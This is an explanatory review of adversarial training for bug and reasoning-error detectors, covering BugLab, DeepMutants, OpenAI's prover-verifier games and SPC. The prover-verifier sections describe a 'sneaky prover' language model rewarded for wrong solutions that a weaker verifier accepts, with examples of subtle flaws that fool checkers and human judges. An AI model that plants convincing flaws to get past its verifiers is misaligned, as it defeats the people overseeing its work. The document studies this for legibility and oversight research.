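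### Did the bugs look natural?

The researchers also compared the kinds of bugs the trained inserter produced with the kinds programmers make. The first three columns below give each kind's share of the bugs. The last two show how well the best detector located bugs in the random test set and how well it chose the repair given the location.

| Kind of bug | Natural | Random | Learned inserter | Place found | Repair chosen |
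|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | 53.8% | 58.6% | 42.5% | 84.9% | 88.4% |
| Comparison operator | 17.1% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 83.9% | 79.3% |
| Argument swap | 11.9% | 8.4% | 23.8% | 85.0% | 57.3% |
| Boolean operator | 8.1% | 2.2% | 6.4% | 71.8% | 99.5% |
| Literal | 3.7% | 11.6% | 12.4% | 71.7% | 74.7% |
| Other binary operator | 3.4% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 83.0% | 85.2% |
| Assignment operator | 1.9% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 96.1% | 99.1% |

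We can measure the distance between two mixtures by the share of bugs that would have to change kind to turn one into the other, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. By this measure, the random mixture is 19.3 points from the natural one and the learned mixture is 23.9 points from it, so training made the inserter's mixture slightly less natural than random choice would have.

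The last two columns suggest why. The reward favours bugs the detector gets wrong, regardless of how often programmers make them. The detector locates argument swaps easily but often chooses the wrong repair, and they make up twice as large a share of the inserter's bugs as of natural ones. Assignment errors are the easiest to find and among the easiest to repair, and the inserter makes fewer of them than random choice would. The inserter does come closer than random choice to the natural share of Boolean operator bugs, but probably only because the detector has trouble locating them.

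Allamanis and colleagues conclude that the inserter's bugs are hard to find but "not necessarily realistic". The comparison is rough, because a bug's kind doesn't determine whether a person would write it. The natural set is also biased. The researcher who filtered it removed many changes to literals because they altered settings rather than fixing bugs, which lowers the natural share of literals.

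The learned inserter produced the better detector all the same. Whatever made its bugs useful, it was not a natural mixture of kinds.

### Why nearly all the warnings were wrong

Allamanis and colleagues then ran their best detector on 4,000 popular Python packages and inspected 1,000 of its warnings. Only 19 pointed to real bugs. Several were copying mistakes. For example, one function was supposed to check the types of a room's ID and a title, but it checked the ID twice. Another accepted a setting that controlled whether to store a result, but always stored it. The researchers reported 11 of the 19 bugs to the projects' developers, who had accepted six of the corrections by the time the paper appeared. Of the other eight bugs, five were too minor to report and three were in abandoned projects or already fixed.

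Most of the real bugs were in tests, logging or error handling. The researchers think that similar mistakes are equally common elsewhere but that programmers find and fix them sooner.

Most of the false warnings concerned literals. Many literals are settings that could reasonably have another value, such as how many times a program retries a failed network connection. Suppose the inserter changes the default from 2 to 1. The new value is just as plausible, so the detector cannot identify the change and its loss is high. BugLab therefore treats the edit as an excellent bug, and the inserter learns to make more like it, while the detector learns to flag ordinary settings as bugs.

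Edits that don't change the program's behaviour cause the same trouble. Examples include the comparison with −1 described earlier and replacing a variable with another that refers to the same object. The detector went on to suggest "repairs" of this second kind in real code. A validity check that ran both versions could reject these edits but not the changed setting, because trying once and trying twice are different behaviour. Rejecting that edit requires a test of what the program is supposed to do.

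There is little evidence that the learned inserter causes all this by favouring useless edits, which a random inserter also makes. Changes to literals make up 12.4% of the learned inserter's bugs and 11.6% of random ones, so it chose them only slightly more often, though it may have changed more of the arbitrary literals. Allamanis and colleagues say only that spurious bugs may be affecting what the detector learns. They inspected only their best detector's warnings, so nobody knows whether a detector trained on random bugs would have done better or worse than 19 in 1,000.

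Some false warnings had no obvious cause. These warnings differed among five separately trained detectors, but averaging the detectors' predictions raised the share of natural bugs located only from 33.5% to 34.4%.

### A second test on mostly clean code

In an independent check, He et al. retrained BugLab's graph network on one kind of bug at a time, using either bugs from BugLab's inserter or random bugs. They tested it on real Python code with roughly 80 to 200 clean functions for every buggy one. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

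| Natural bugs in the test | Training bugs | Warnings | Buggy functions flagged | Bugs located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 variable misuses | Random | about 9,300 | 122 | 53 |
| | Learned inserter | about 14,700 | 170 | 52 |
| 491 wrong operators | Random | about 3,700 | 209 | 179 |
| | Learned inserter | about 8,800 | 273 | 183 |
| 246 argument swaps | Random | about 12,400 | 123 | 84 |
| | Learned inserter | about 15,700 | 127 | 79 |

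The detector trained with the learned inserter flagged more of the buggy functions than the one trained on random bugs, but it didn't locate many more of the bugs. For variable misuses, it issued over 5,000 more warnings and located one fewer bug. A programmer would soon switch off either detector, but the one trained on random bugs would waste less of their time.

The result is more favourable to BugLab after a second round of training on a few hundred real bugs and a large amount of clean code. For wrong operators, the detector that started with the learned inserter located 156 of the 491 bugs, while the one that started with random bugs located 57. Of the functions each detector flagged, 52% and 45% respectively were buggy. This is the strongest evidence that a detector learns something useful from the learned inserter's bugs and can apply it once it has seen how rare real bugs are. The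 evidence covers only one kind of bug, because for the other two kinds both detectors flagged so few functions that they located ten bugs or fewer.

Neither half of this comparison isolates the adversary's effect as well as the original experiment does. He and colleagues used a fixed set of random bugs, whereas BugLab kept making new ones, which may account for some of the difference. He and colleagues also trained separately for each kind of bug, so the inserter could not shift towards argument swaps.

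### An inserter that aims for plausible bugs

*DeepMutants* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2021), which appeared two months after BugLab, trains an inserter alongside the detector but doesn't reward it for fooling the detector. The inserter is a *masked language model*, which learns to fill in a hidden piece of code from the code around it. To make a bug, the system hides one item, such as a variable name, and replaces it with a guess from the model that differs from the original. Early in training, the guesses are nearly random and the bugs are easy to find. As the model improves, its wrong guesses become more plausible and the bugs get harder, even though the inserter gets no feedback on what the detector missed. This is similar to ELECTRA, the language-model method described earlier.

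The detectors were tested on natural bugs in Java. A transformer located 18.5% of variable misuses when trained with random bugs throughout, and 32.5% when trained with the plausible bugs. For wrong operators, the figure rose from 35.6% to 43.3%. For calls to the wrong function, which BugLab does not cover, it rose from 3.9% to 8.7%. The test contained only 118 variable misuses and 171 wrong operators, so the exact gains are uncertain.

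The ranking was reversed on artificial variable misuses, where the detector trained on random bugs located 85.1% and the one trained on plausible bugs located 48.5%. When Richter and Wehrheim trained the plausible-bug detector further on two million random bugs, it caught up on the artificial test, but its score on natural variable misuses fell from 32.5% to 24.5%. For wrong operators, the extra training improved its scores on both artificial and natural bugs.

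Plausible bugs brought larger gains on some natural bugs than BugLab's adversary did, but the languages, models and test sets all differ, and neither team tried the other's inserter. The Java experiment does show that an inserter can beat random choice without being an adversary. To establish that an adversary is worth training, an experiment would need to compare it with an inserter of plausible bugs as well as a random one.

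### Inserters that write their own edits

More recent inserters are language models that can write any edit, so they are no longer limited to a list of possible bugs. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, the inserter may remove pieces of code or reverse changes from a project's history. The system also reuses failed repairs as starting points for new bugs. The flaws in those repairs are partly natural, since the model made them while trying to fix the program.

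This freedom makes unrealistic bugs more likely, and some newer systems use real mistakes to counteract that. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* reports that a reward based only on unit tests can lead the inserter towards unrealistic bugs, so it ties training to a reference collection of bugs. Before the game begins, *SWE-growth* gives its inserter examples built from problems that developers have already resolved. BugLab, by contrast, used no natural bugs in training.

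These three systems train the second player to repair bugs, and every program it receives is broken. In the anchored game, it also sees the output of the failing tests. This training can produce a better repairer, but it doesn't teach the model to leave bug-free code unchanged, which is what BugLab's detector did worst at.

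## What happens when a prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that a verifier accepts?

The sneaky prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained at OpenAI in 2024 reads a school mathematics problem and writes a whole solution from scratch, whereas BugLab's inserter edits code that already works. The prover earns a reward if its final answer is wrong and the detector accepts the solution.

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a language model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones. The researchers wanted solutions to be *legible*, meaning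 clear and easy to check, and hoped that a strong model that had to convince a much weaker one would also write solutions that people could check.

### How each round works

The researchers used GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems with known numerical answers, and about 100,000 similar problems that they generated with ChatGPT. The validity check is a program that compares a solution's final answer with the known one. A solution with a wrong answer must contain a flaw, but the check doesn't show where. It also counts a solution as correct if faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer.

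Kirchner and colleagues split the problems at random into two halves, one for each player, so a detector that memorised the answers to its own half would gain nothing on the prover's half. Both players came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the prover's pretraining had used about 1,000 times as much computation as the detector's. A round then goes as follows:

1. The initial prover solves the problems in the detector's half and gets some of them wrong by accident. From the second round on, solutions by the provers from earlier rounds replace some of these. Each prover contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
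2. The detector trains on these solutions.
3. The detector's weights stay fixed while the prover trains on its own half. A prompt assigns it the helpful or the sneaky role at random.
4. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

Both players then restart from their initial weights, and only the collection of solutions carries over. The collection still contains some of the initial prover's accidental mistakes, so the verifier, unlike BugLab's detector, learns from both accidental and inserted flaws.

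The detector learns by comparing a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. If it gives them the scores *s*<sub>correct</sub> and *s*<sub>wrong</sub>, its loss is

−log σ(*s*<sub>correct</sub> − *s*<sub>wrong</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

The loss is 0.13 if the correct solution scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the wrong solution scores 2 points higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a small extra penalty keeps the scores themselves close to zero.

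The sneaky prover is prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and the task is presented as making a study aid for the user. The prover is also told that it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. The reward then determines what the prover learns.

### Three ways to reward the prover

The researchers tried three rewards. Let *s* be the detector's score for a solution and *m* the average score of all the solutions the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role.

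- **Signed relative convincingness:** a solution that scores above average earns *s* − *m* if it fits the role and −(*s* − *m*) if it doesn't. Any other solution earns −1.
- **Correctness-gated convincingness:** a solution earns *s* if it fits the role and −2 if it doesn't.
- **Score alone:** every solution earns *s*. There are no roles, and the prover's only aim is a high score.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to one problem, with an average score of 0.5. The first two columns of rewards are for when it plays the sneaky role.

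| Solution | Score | Signed relative | Gated | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and convincing | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct and convincing | 2.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct and unconvincing | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The first two rewards both favour convincing wrong solutions but differ on unconvincing ones. Under the gated reward, an unconvincing wrong solution earns 1.5 more than an unconvincing correct one, so the sneaky prover can increase its reward just by getting the answer wrong. Under the signed reward, unconvincing solutions earn −1 whether they are wrong or correct, so the prover gains nothing from a wrong answer unless the solution is more convincing than average.

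The signed reward can favour a correct solution over a wrong one, even though the sneaky prover's role is to write wrong ones. A correct solution that scores 0.4 above average gets a reward of −0.4, while a clumsy wrong one gets −1. The theory's conditions forbid this ordering. The gated reward meets those conditions as long as no score falls below −2, but it worked less well.

### Why the gated reward did worse

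With the signed reward, the sneaky prover needed more training in each later round before its wrong solutions became convincing, as expected if the detector was improving. With the gated reward, the number of training steps needed fell between the second and fourth rounds and began to rise only from the sixth. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but took longer to make its solutions convincing.

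Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles. Most of the helpful prover's solutions are correct and most of the sneaky prover's are wrong, so if the two write differently, the detector can tell correct from incorrect solutions by style without checking the mathematics. Balancing correct and incorrect solutions doesn't prevent this, because most of the correct ones still come from the helpful prover and most of the incorrect ones from the sneaky prover.

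The researchers measured how different the styles were by training a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. They repeated this every 400 training steps and scored how well the model separated the two roles, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the signed reward, the score came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last one. With the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

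This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the researchers didn't test whether the gated reward works when the two roles are forced to write alike. The signed reward also had an advantage, because they had tuned the proportions of old and new solutions in the detector's training data for it and reused those proportions for the gated reward. They also say that the gated version may have just needed more rounds.

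Pahwa and colleagues close this same leak by having their inserter write the clean samples too. The score-only version closes it in a similar way, because one prover with one prompt writes both the correct and the incorrect solutions.

### Was the detector harder to fool?

The sneaky prover needed more and more steps, which is weak evidence that the detector improved. The sneaky prover shares its weights with the helpful prover, so training the helpful prover may have slowed it down. Kirchner and colleagues therefore froze the detectors from five successive rounds and attacked each with new provers that had only the sneaky task. They ran the attack with each of the three rewards.

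The attackers generally needed more steps to beat detectors from later rounds. When the detector had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining computation, no attacker beat a detector from any round after the first within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the fifth round. Two of the attacks used rewards that these detectors had not been trained against, so the detectors had learned more than how to resist one opponent. The researchers say the set of attacks is far from complete.

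A prover can sometimes get wrong answers accepted without being trained to do so, though how often depends on the task and the models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested this by instructing the language model Sonnet 4.6 to argue for a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions. The verifier, the smaller model Haiku 4.5, was not told about the instruction. It accepted the wrong answer 6.1% of the time, or 9.1% when the prover used a more strategic approach. According to the paper, these figures cover two particular strategies and put no limit on what an adaptive prover could do. OpenAI's sneaky prover was adaptive, because it could keep trying until it found something that worked.

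It is less clear whether the detector improved on natural mistakes. The closest test used solutions from the helpful prover, whose mistakes are natural because it loses reward for them. For each problem, the detector scored equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The solution with the highest score was correct more often in later rounds.

But each detector judged solutions by the prover from its own round. Later provers had been trained to write solutions that a detector could check, so the task may have become easier without the detectors improving. Testing every detector on the same natural mistakes, such as those of the initial prover, would have shown whether the detectors improved.

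### Did the flaws become subtler?

The published examples show high-scoring wrong solutions from different stages. One, from early in the second round, is for a problem about how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after Alex sells 60% of them. The solution discusses what lemonade is, whether Alex's relatives put pressure on him, and what fate might have had in store. It does hardly any arithmetic, a degenerate flaw that would fool no human reader.

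A wrong solution from the end of the fourth round is much more convincing. In the problem, two people split the cost of paint for areas that total 1,150 square feet, and each gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds the areas correctly, and its only mistake is to give 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three and answers $100 each instead of $75.

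OpenAI shows a similar change on a single problem. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution labelled round 1 correctly works out Shawna's age as 9 but then gives 5 times 9 as 36, an error a calculator would catch. The solution labelled round 3 multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. All its arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the mistake.

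Some late flaws are less subtle. In another solution from the end of the fourth round, November has 11 days and 70 divided by 75 is 16.67. The detector also gave this solution a high score.

For a more systematic measure, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose from round to round, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. So the flaws became more isolated, with sound reasoning around them, but GPT-4 could still recognise them when it looked at the portions that contained them.

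### What happened when people checked the solutions

The researchers also asked people to judge whether the sneaky solutions were correct. The judges were right fairly often, but less often in later rounds. This is the only evidence that the flaws became harder for people to find, and it comes from a pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed.

Ten people judged the solutions, with up to one minute for each. They worked through the rounds in order over a month, so they had more experience by the later rounds. If practice improved their accuracy, the subtler flaws had a larger effect than the one measured. If they got tired or bored, that could explain the whole decline in accuracy. Becoming more trusting would also have lowered their accuracy, because most of the solutions were wrong.

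The same ten people judged solutions from three rounds of the score-only version, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Fatigue should have lowered their accuracy here too, so this is a slight reason to think that the decline on sneaky solutions was real. In later rounds of this version, the prover needed more steps before its answers went wrong, so a detector can get harder to fool without any clear change in how well people judge the solutions.

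The main study was much better, but it did not include the sneaky prover. Its 75 participants judged solutions by the helpful prover and by the model trained only for correct answers. They had 45 seconds per solution, saw the rounds in random order, and worked for at most four hours. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. The researchers also left out problems on which a prover was always right or always wrong, about a third of those in each round.

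The participants judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as the initial prover's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. They became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the model trained only for correct answers as its training went on, especially on problems that it couldn't reliably solve.

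The researchers had hoped for this result, and were surprised that a habit the prover learned from convincing a small model carried over to people. The result shows that the game changed how the helpful prover writes, but not how much the sneaky role contributed, because nobody ran the same study on a helpful prover trained without a sneaky one.

### How much weaker should the detector be?

Training went much the same way when the detector's pretraining used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. The game worked badly when the detector's pretraining used less or more than that.

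With one ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When asked for the age of Shawna's father, a prover from that run wrote sentence after sentence about introducing useful concepts, multiplied 3 by 5 to get 190, and gave its final answer in dollars. Training against a detector that rewards such output can't do much to make the prover's explanations clearer.

When the detector was equal to the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round. The prover solved many problems, but its solutions were hard to read, though the human scores for readability come from the flawed pilot. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, and so always finds a way past it. If so, the detector must be strong enough to check a solution but different enough from the prover to be hard to predict.

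As with the very small detector, poorly chosen training settings could also explain this. The researchers chose the proportions of old and new solutions using a detector with a thousandth of the prover's computation, then used the same proportions for every other size. They chose the score-only version's proportions separately, but also by testing a single size. That version showed a similar pattern, with the largest gains for detectors that had between about a three-hundredth and a hundredth of the prover's computation.

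A stronger prover can be harder to check even when nobody trains it to deceive. *Variation in Verification* (2025) measured how often several verifiers rejected wrong solutions by several models. On mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker provers often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

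The sneaky solution about Shawna's father has the same form, with one wrong number near the start and correct arithmetic after it. This resemblance makes it more plausible that late sneaky flaws are useful practice for catching the natural mistakes of strong models, but it is only between a few examples and a general description, and it doesn't cover solutions like the lemonade one. A detector's size is also a poor guide to how well it will do, since the detector in this example was more than twice as large as the stronger model it was judging.

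### Why clear solutions cost accuracy

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. OpenAI reports that the prover improved half as much, and Kim and Lee report final accuracies of about 60% and 80%. This gap in accuracy is called the *legibility tax*.

The prover loses accuracy at least partly because it works out the answer in the same text that the verifier grades. Trying a second method or rechecking a doubtful step may help the prover find the answer, but it can also make the solution harder to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to write up the result, and they note that their own measurement may therefore exaggerate the loss of accuracy.

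The problem persists in newer models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models and gave weaker models increasingly long portions of each to see how much this helped them find the answer. The leading open models did relatively poorly. But the test only measures whether a weaker model can use the reasoning, and a weaker model might follow an argument without noticing a flaw in it.

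### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee implemented the two-model idea with the fixed solver and the translator described earlier. Both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, an older and fairly weak language model that solved only 9.6% of the test problems before training. The detector was smaller, with 1.5 billion parameters.

The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, and after training it did so on 99.8% of the test problems, so almost no accuracy was lost. Making the translator's text clearer can't make the solver worse, because the translator never has to find the answer.

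The sneaky role also becomes easier. A sneaky prover has to solve the problem, at least roughly, to be sure of avoiding the right answer. The sneaky translator is given the correct answer along with the solver's work, and only has to argue convincingly for a different answer. It can invent a flaw or, if the solver got the problem wrong, make the solver's own mistake more convincing, in which case the inserted flaw is also a natural one.

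The solver is wrong on about 43% of the test problems. On those problems, the faithful translator has to keep the wrong answer, and in Kim and Lee's theory it is rewarded for making that answer convincing, so it is in effect a second sneaky translator. Their proof allows for this, because a sound detector would reject both translators.

The experiment's reward was meant to discourage the faithful translator from making wrong solutions convincing. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation that scores above average loses reward in proportion to how far above average it is, while one that scores below average loses a flat 2 points. The system compares only four translations at a time and rescales their scores, so an above-average translation always loses less than 2 points. For example, if two translations of a wrong solution have rescaled scores of 1 and −1, the more convincing one loses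 1 point and the less convincing one loses 2. The faithful translator therefore still has an incentive to make wrong solutions fairly convincing, though no longer as convincing as possible.

As in the original game, the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to get its solutions past the detector. Kim and Lee take this as a sign that the detector had become more robust. They did not attack frozen detectors with new translators, so their evidence is weaker than OpenAI's.

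One of the paper's examples raises doubt about how much clearer the translations became. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total, which is 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the faithful translator's text was long-winded but included the addition. After eight rounds, it gave the 42, worked out the 126 and then stated the answer, 168, without adding the two numbers.

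The trained sneaky translator wrote almost the same text, with the same two steps, but gave the answer as 126. A reader can tell which text is right only by working out the last step themselves. Kim and Lee say that the faithful version "gets straight to the point", but it omits the one step that justifies its answer. They publish only this problem, so the omission may be unusual. Without a test on people, though, there is no other evidence of whether the shorter texts were also easier to check.

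More encouragingly, training made the inserted flaw more realistic in this one example. Before training, the sneaky translator reached 168, added the first day's 42 a second time to get 210, and wrote that the detector would be convinced. After training, it never added the 42 at all. The original Llama model, before any training, had made the same mistake by accident on this problem and answered 126.

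### Could a sneaky prover train a critic?

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that their sneaky prover could supply flawed work for training critics, which are models that write descriptions of mistakes. Contractors supplied the flawed work for CriticGPT by inserting bugs.

No published experiment appears to have tried this with OpenAI's prover. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions for testing detectors, mentions the sneaky prover as a possible source but takes its own flaws from elsewhere. Some are wrong solutions chosen for their difficulty. Others come from models prompted to introduce a flaw, and experts checked and sometimes rewrote these. Its makers hope that the flaws experts revised most heavily will cover kinds of error that adversarial training alone might miss.

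A proper test would train one critic on sneaky solutions and another on the same number of accidental mistakes or prompted flaws, then compare them on new accidental mistakes. A critic needs to learn where a solution goes wrong, but the sneaky prover's reward depends only on the final answer, so someone would also have to label the location of each error. In the paint problem, for example, they would have to find the bad quotient.

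Two later systems avoid that work by having the inserter change a single step. In *SPC* (2025), a "sneaky generator" rewrites one step of an existing solution to introduce an error, and a critic trains on the results. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also trains an inserter to corrupt correct steps, against a detector that judges each step.

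## Can the same game teach a critic to find the wrong step in a chain of reasoning?

A detector trained in this game can get better at judging natural reasoning steps, but in the main experiment most of the gain may have come before the inserter had learned anything from the game. In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), both players start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The inserter rewrites one correct step in the solution to a mathematics problem to make it wrong. The detector reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, writes a short critique, and declares the step correct or incorrect. It never sees the rest of the solution, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' detector scores whole solutions.

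### Where the two players start

Both players first learn from PRM800K, an OpenAI collection of 800,000 model-written reasoning steps that people labelled correct or incorrect. For many partial solutions, it contains both a correct and an incorrect next step. The researchers showed GPT-4 both steps and asked it to explain how to turn the correct one into the incorrect one, while pretending not to have seen the incorrect one. GPT-4 first chose one of five types of error: faulty logic, a miscalculation, a misread condition, a wrong rule or formula, or a wrong approach. The inserter then learned to imitate about 13,000 of these rewrites. Unlike BugLab's inserter, it therefore starts from mistakes that a model made by accident.

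For the detector, a small reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote long critiques of labelled steps, and GPT-4 shortened them. The researchers kept about 21,800 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels. Both players depend on these existing human labels, although the game needs no new ones.

### When a rewritten step counts as an error

A single step in a solution usually has no answer key to check it against, the way code has tests. The validity check therefore uses a *solver*, the language model that wrote the original solution. The solver finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The rewrite counts as an error only if the solver gets the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one.

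Suppose a jacket costs $80, a shop takes 25% off, and the customer then pays 10% tax. The original step gives the discounted price as $60, and the solver usually goes on to the right answer, $66. The inserter rewrites the step so that the shop takes off $25, leaving $55. The rewrite is valid if the solver then answers $60.50 every time, but invalid if the solver even once corrects the discount to $20 and reaches $66.

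The inserter earns +1 for a valid error that the detector misses, and −1 if the rewrite is invalid or the detector catches the error. The detector, which also judges unaltered correct steps, earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one.

At first the inserter rarely won. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the solver, only 21.5% of the inserter's rewrites were valid, and 20.6% of those got past the initial detector, so about 4% of all rewrites earned +1. The researchers therefore trained the inserter in each round on 2,000 rewrites of each of three kinds: valid and missed, valid and caught, and invalid.

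Training subtracts the average reward, which is −1/3 for this mixture, from each rewrite's reward. If we ignore a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, a winning rewrite gets a weight of 1 − (−1/3) = 4/3, and a losing one gets −1 − (−1/3) = −2/3. The inserter becomes more likely to write the winners and less likely to write the losers, and training discourages invalid rewrites as strongly as detected ones.

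When the researchers left out the invalid rewrites, which removed the penalty for invalid edits, the trained inserter produced valid errors only 12.1% of the time. The detector missed 19.6% of those errors, slightly less than before training.

### What the detector gained

The researchers tested the detector on natural mistakes from three human-labeled datasets. ProcessBench contains solutions by 12 language models, DeltaBench contains long solutions by reasoning models, and PRM800K supplied held-out steps. Each test has equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, so guessing would score 50%.

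| Detector | ProcessBench, average | PRM800K, correct steps passed | PRM800K, wrong steps caught | DeltaBench, correct steps passed | DeltaBench, wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 70.8% | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After round 1 | 76.8% | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| After round 2 | 77.7% | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

Averaged over correct and incorrect steps, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K and from 54.9% to 60.5% on DeltaBench. On ProcessBench, the finished detector also beat the 75.2% scored by the reasoning model that supplied its first critiques. These figures aren't comparable with ordinary ProcessBench scores, which measure how well a model finds the first mistake in a complete solution.

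On PRM800K, the detector caught only 2.7 points more of the wrong steps after the game, and most of the gain in its average came from fewer false alarms. On DeltaBench, which tests long reasoning, it caught 11.2 points fewer wrong steps than before the game. It became better balanced there, and its average rose, only because it accepted many more correct steps.

Fewer false alarms are still useful. At the PRM800K rates, if one step in ten is wrong, about 20% of the initial detector's warnings would be correct, compared with 25% of the final detector's.

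The researchers also had the detector check steps while another model solved a problem. If the detector rejected a step, the solver rewrote it, up to five times. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.0% to 54.5%. A majority vote over five ordinary solutions did about as well (55.6%), and the two methods together reached 62.8%. The researchers didn't test a solver that rewrote randomly chosen steps, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

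### Why the new inserter played the old detector

In the first round, the initial inserter played the initial detector, and both then trained on the results. When the two new versions played each other, the inserter got only 13.2% of its valid errors past the detector. Training a detector on data from both rounds lowered its ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%.

The researchers then matched the new inserter against the old detector, which missed 32.5% of its errors. They combined this data with the data from the first round and retrained the old detector on all of it. This produced the final detector, which scored 77.7%.

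They suspect that the lopsided game caused overfitting, because a detector that nearly always wins sees few errors it can learn from. Mislabelled rewrites could also contribute. Suppose 5% of the "valid" errors are correct steps, and the detector rightly passes them all. They would make up 15% of the errors that the old detector missed, but 38% of those that the new one missed. As the detector improved, a larger share of its apparent misses would come from mistakes in the validity check.

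The successful version also had the advantage of training only on critiques from the old detector, the same model that was being retrained. In the failed version, some of the critiques came from a different model. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of a more even game.

Most of the detector's gain on ProcessBench came before the inserter was trained to fool it. The detector gained 6.0 of its 6.9 points in the first round, when the inserter had only learned to imitate GPT-4's rewrites. The second round, with an inserter that had trained against the detector, added 0.9 points, which could be chance on a test of 3,400 steps. That round added more on PRM800K (3.0 points) and DeltaBench (1.7), but it also doubled the amount of training data. A control with the same amount of data from the first-round inserter would have shown how much of the second-round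 gains came from training the inserter against the detector.

The inserted errors became harder for a frozen copy of the initial detector to find. It missed 20.6% of the initial inserter's valid errors, 32.5% of the second version's and 30.3% of the last version's. The last version was no better at evading the detector than the one before it, but it produced valid errors more often than the initial inserter, 33.6% of the time compared with 21.5%.

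### Which errors does the validity check leave out?

The check rejects an error if the solver recovers from it even once, and reasoning models recover often. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put an arithmetic mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer to 55–78% of grade-school problems even though the reasoning never corrected the mistake. In one case the reasoning ended at $20 because of the error, and the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On MATH500 the models recovered this way in 41–59% of cases.

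Another model, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected the mistake openly. It got the right answer on 63% of the grade-school problems and 93% of the harder ones, counting both open and silent corrections. The models still recovered silently on unpublished problems and when Phan and colleagues hid the question, so the models were not simply remembering the answers or solving the problems again.

The solvers in *SPC* were ordinary language models, which may recover less often. But the check rejected nearly four-fifths of the initial inserter's rewrites, and some of those probably contained real errors, though the researchers don't report how many.

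The check is most likely to leave out slips that a solver can easily recheck. The solver can still see the problem and the earlier steps, so it may correct a wrong sum or a miscopied number in the next step. The check also leaves out errors that don't affect the answer. If a problem asks for the positive solution of *x*² = 9, a person labelling the steps would mark the claim that 3 is the *only* solution as wrong, but the solver would still answer 3. The same is true of missing justifications and false reasons for true claims. An error that lowers the solver's success rate from 90% to 20% also fails the check, although it would do a lot of damage in practice.

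The inserter loses reward for all of these, so training moves it further away from them. In effect, it has to fool the solver before it can fool the detector.

The strict rule has some support, because models rarely recover from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues' percentages for unaltered reasoning imply that when the reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion, the models still gave the right answer in at most 11% of cases. Errors that the solver can't undo may therefore resemble natural ones more than easily repaired slips do. The comparison is not quite fair, since natural mistakes tend to occur on problems that the model finds hard, while the researchers inserted errors into easy problems too.

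The original step has to lead to the right answer at least 75% of the time, which excludes other natural mistakes. About 90% of the training data came from problems that the solver got right in only one or two of four initial attempts. On these problems, a step usually meets the 75% requirement only after the difficult part of the solution. The data therefore probably contains few errors made while a solver is still unsure how to proceed, though the researchers don't report where in the solutions the errors occur.

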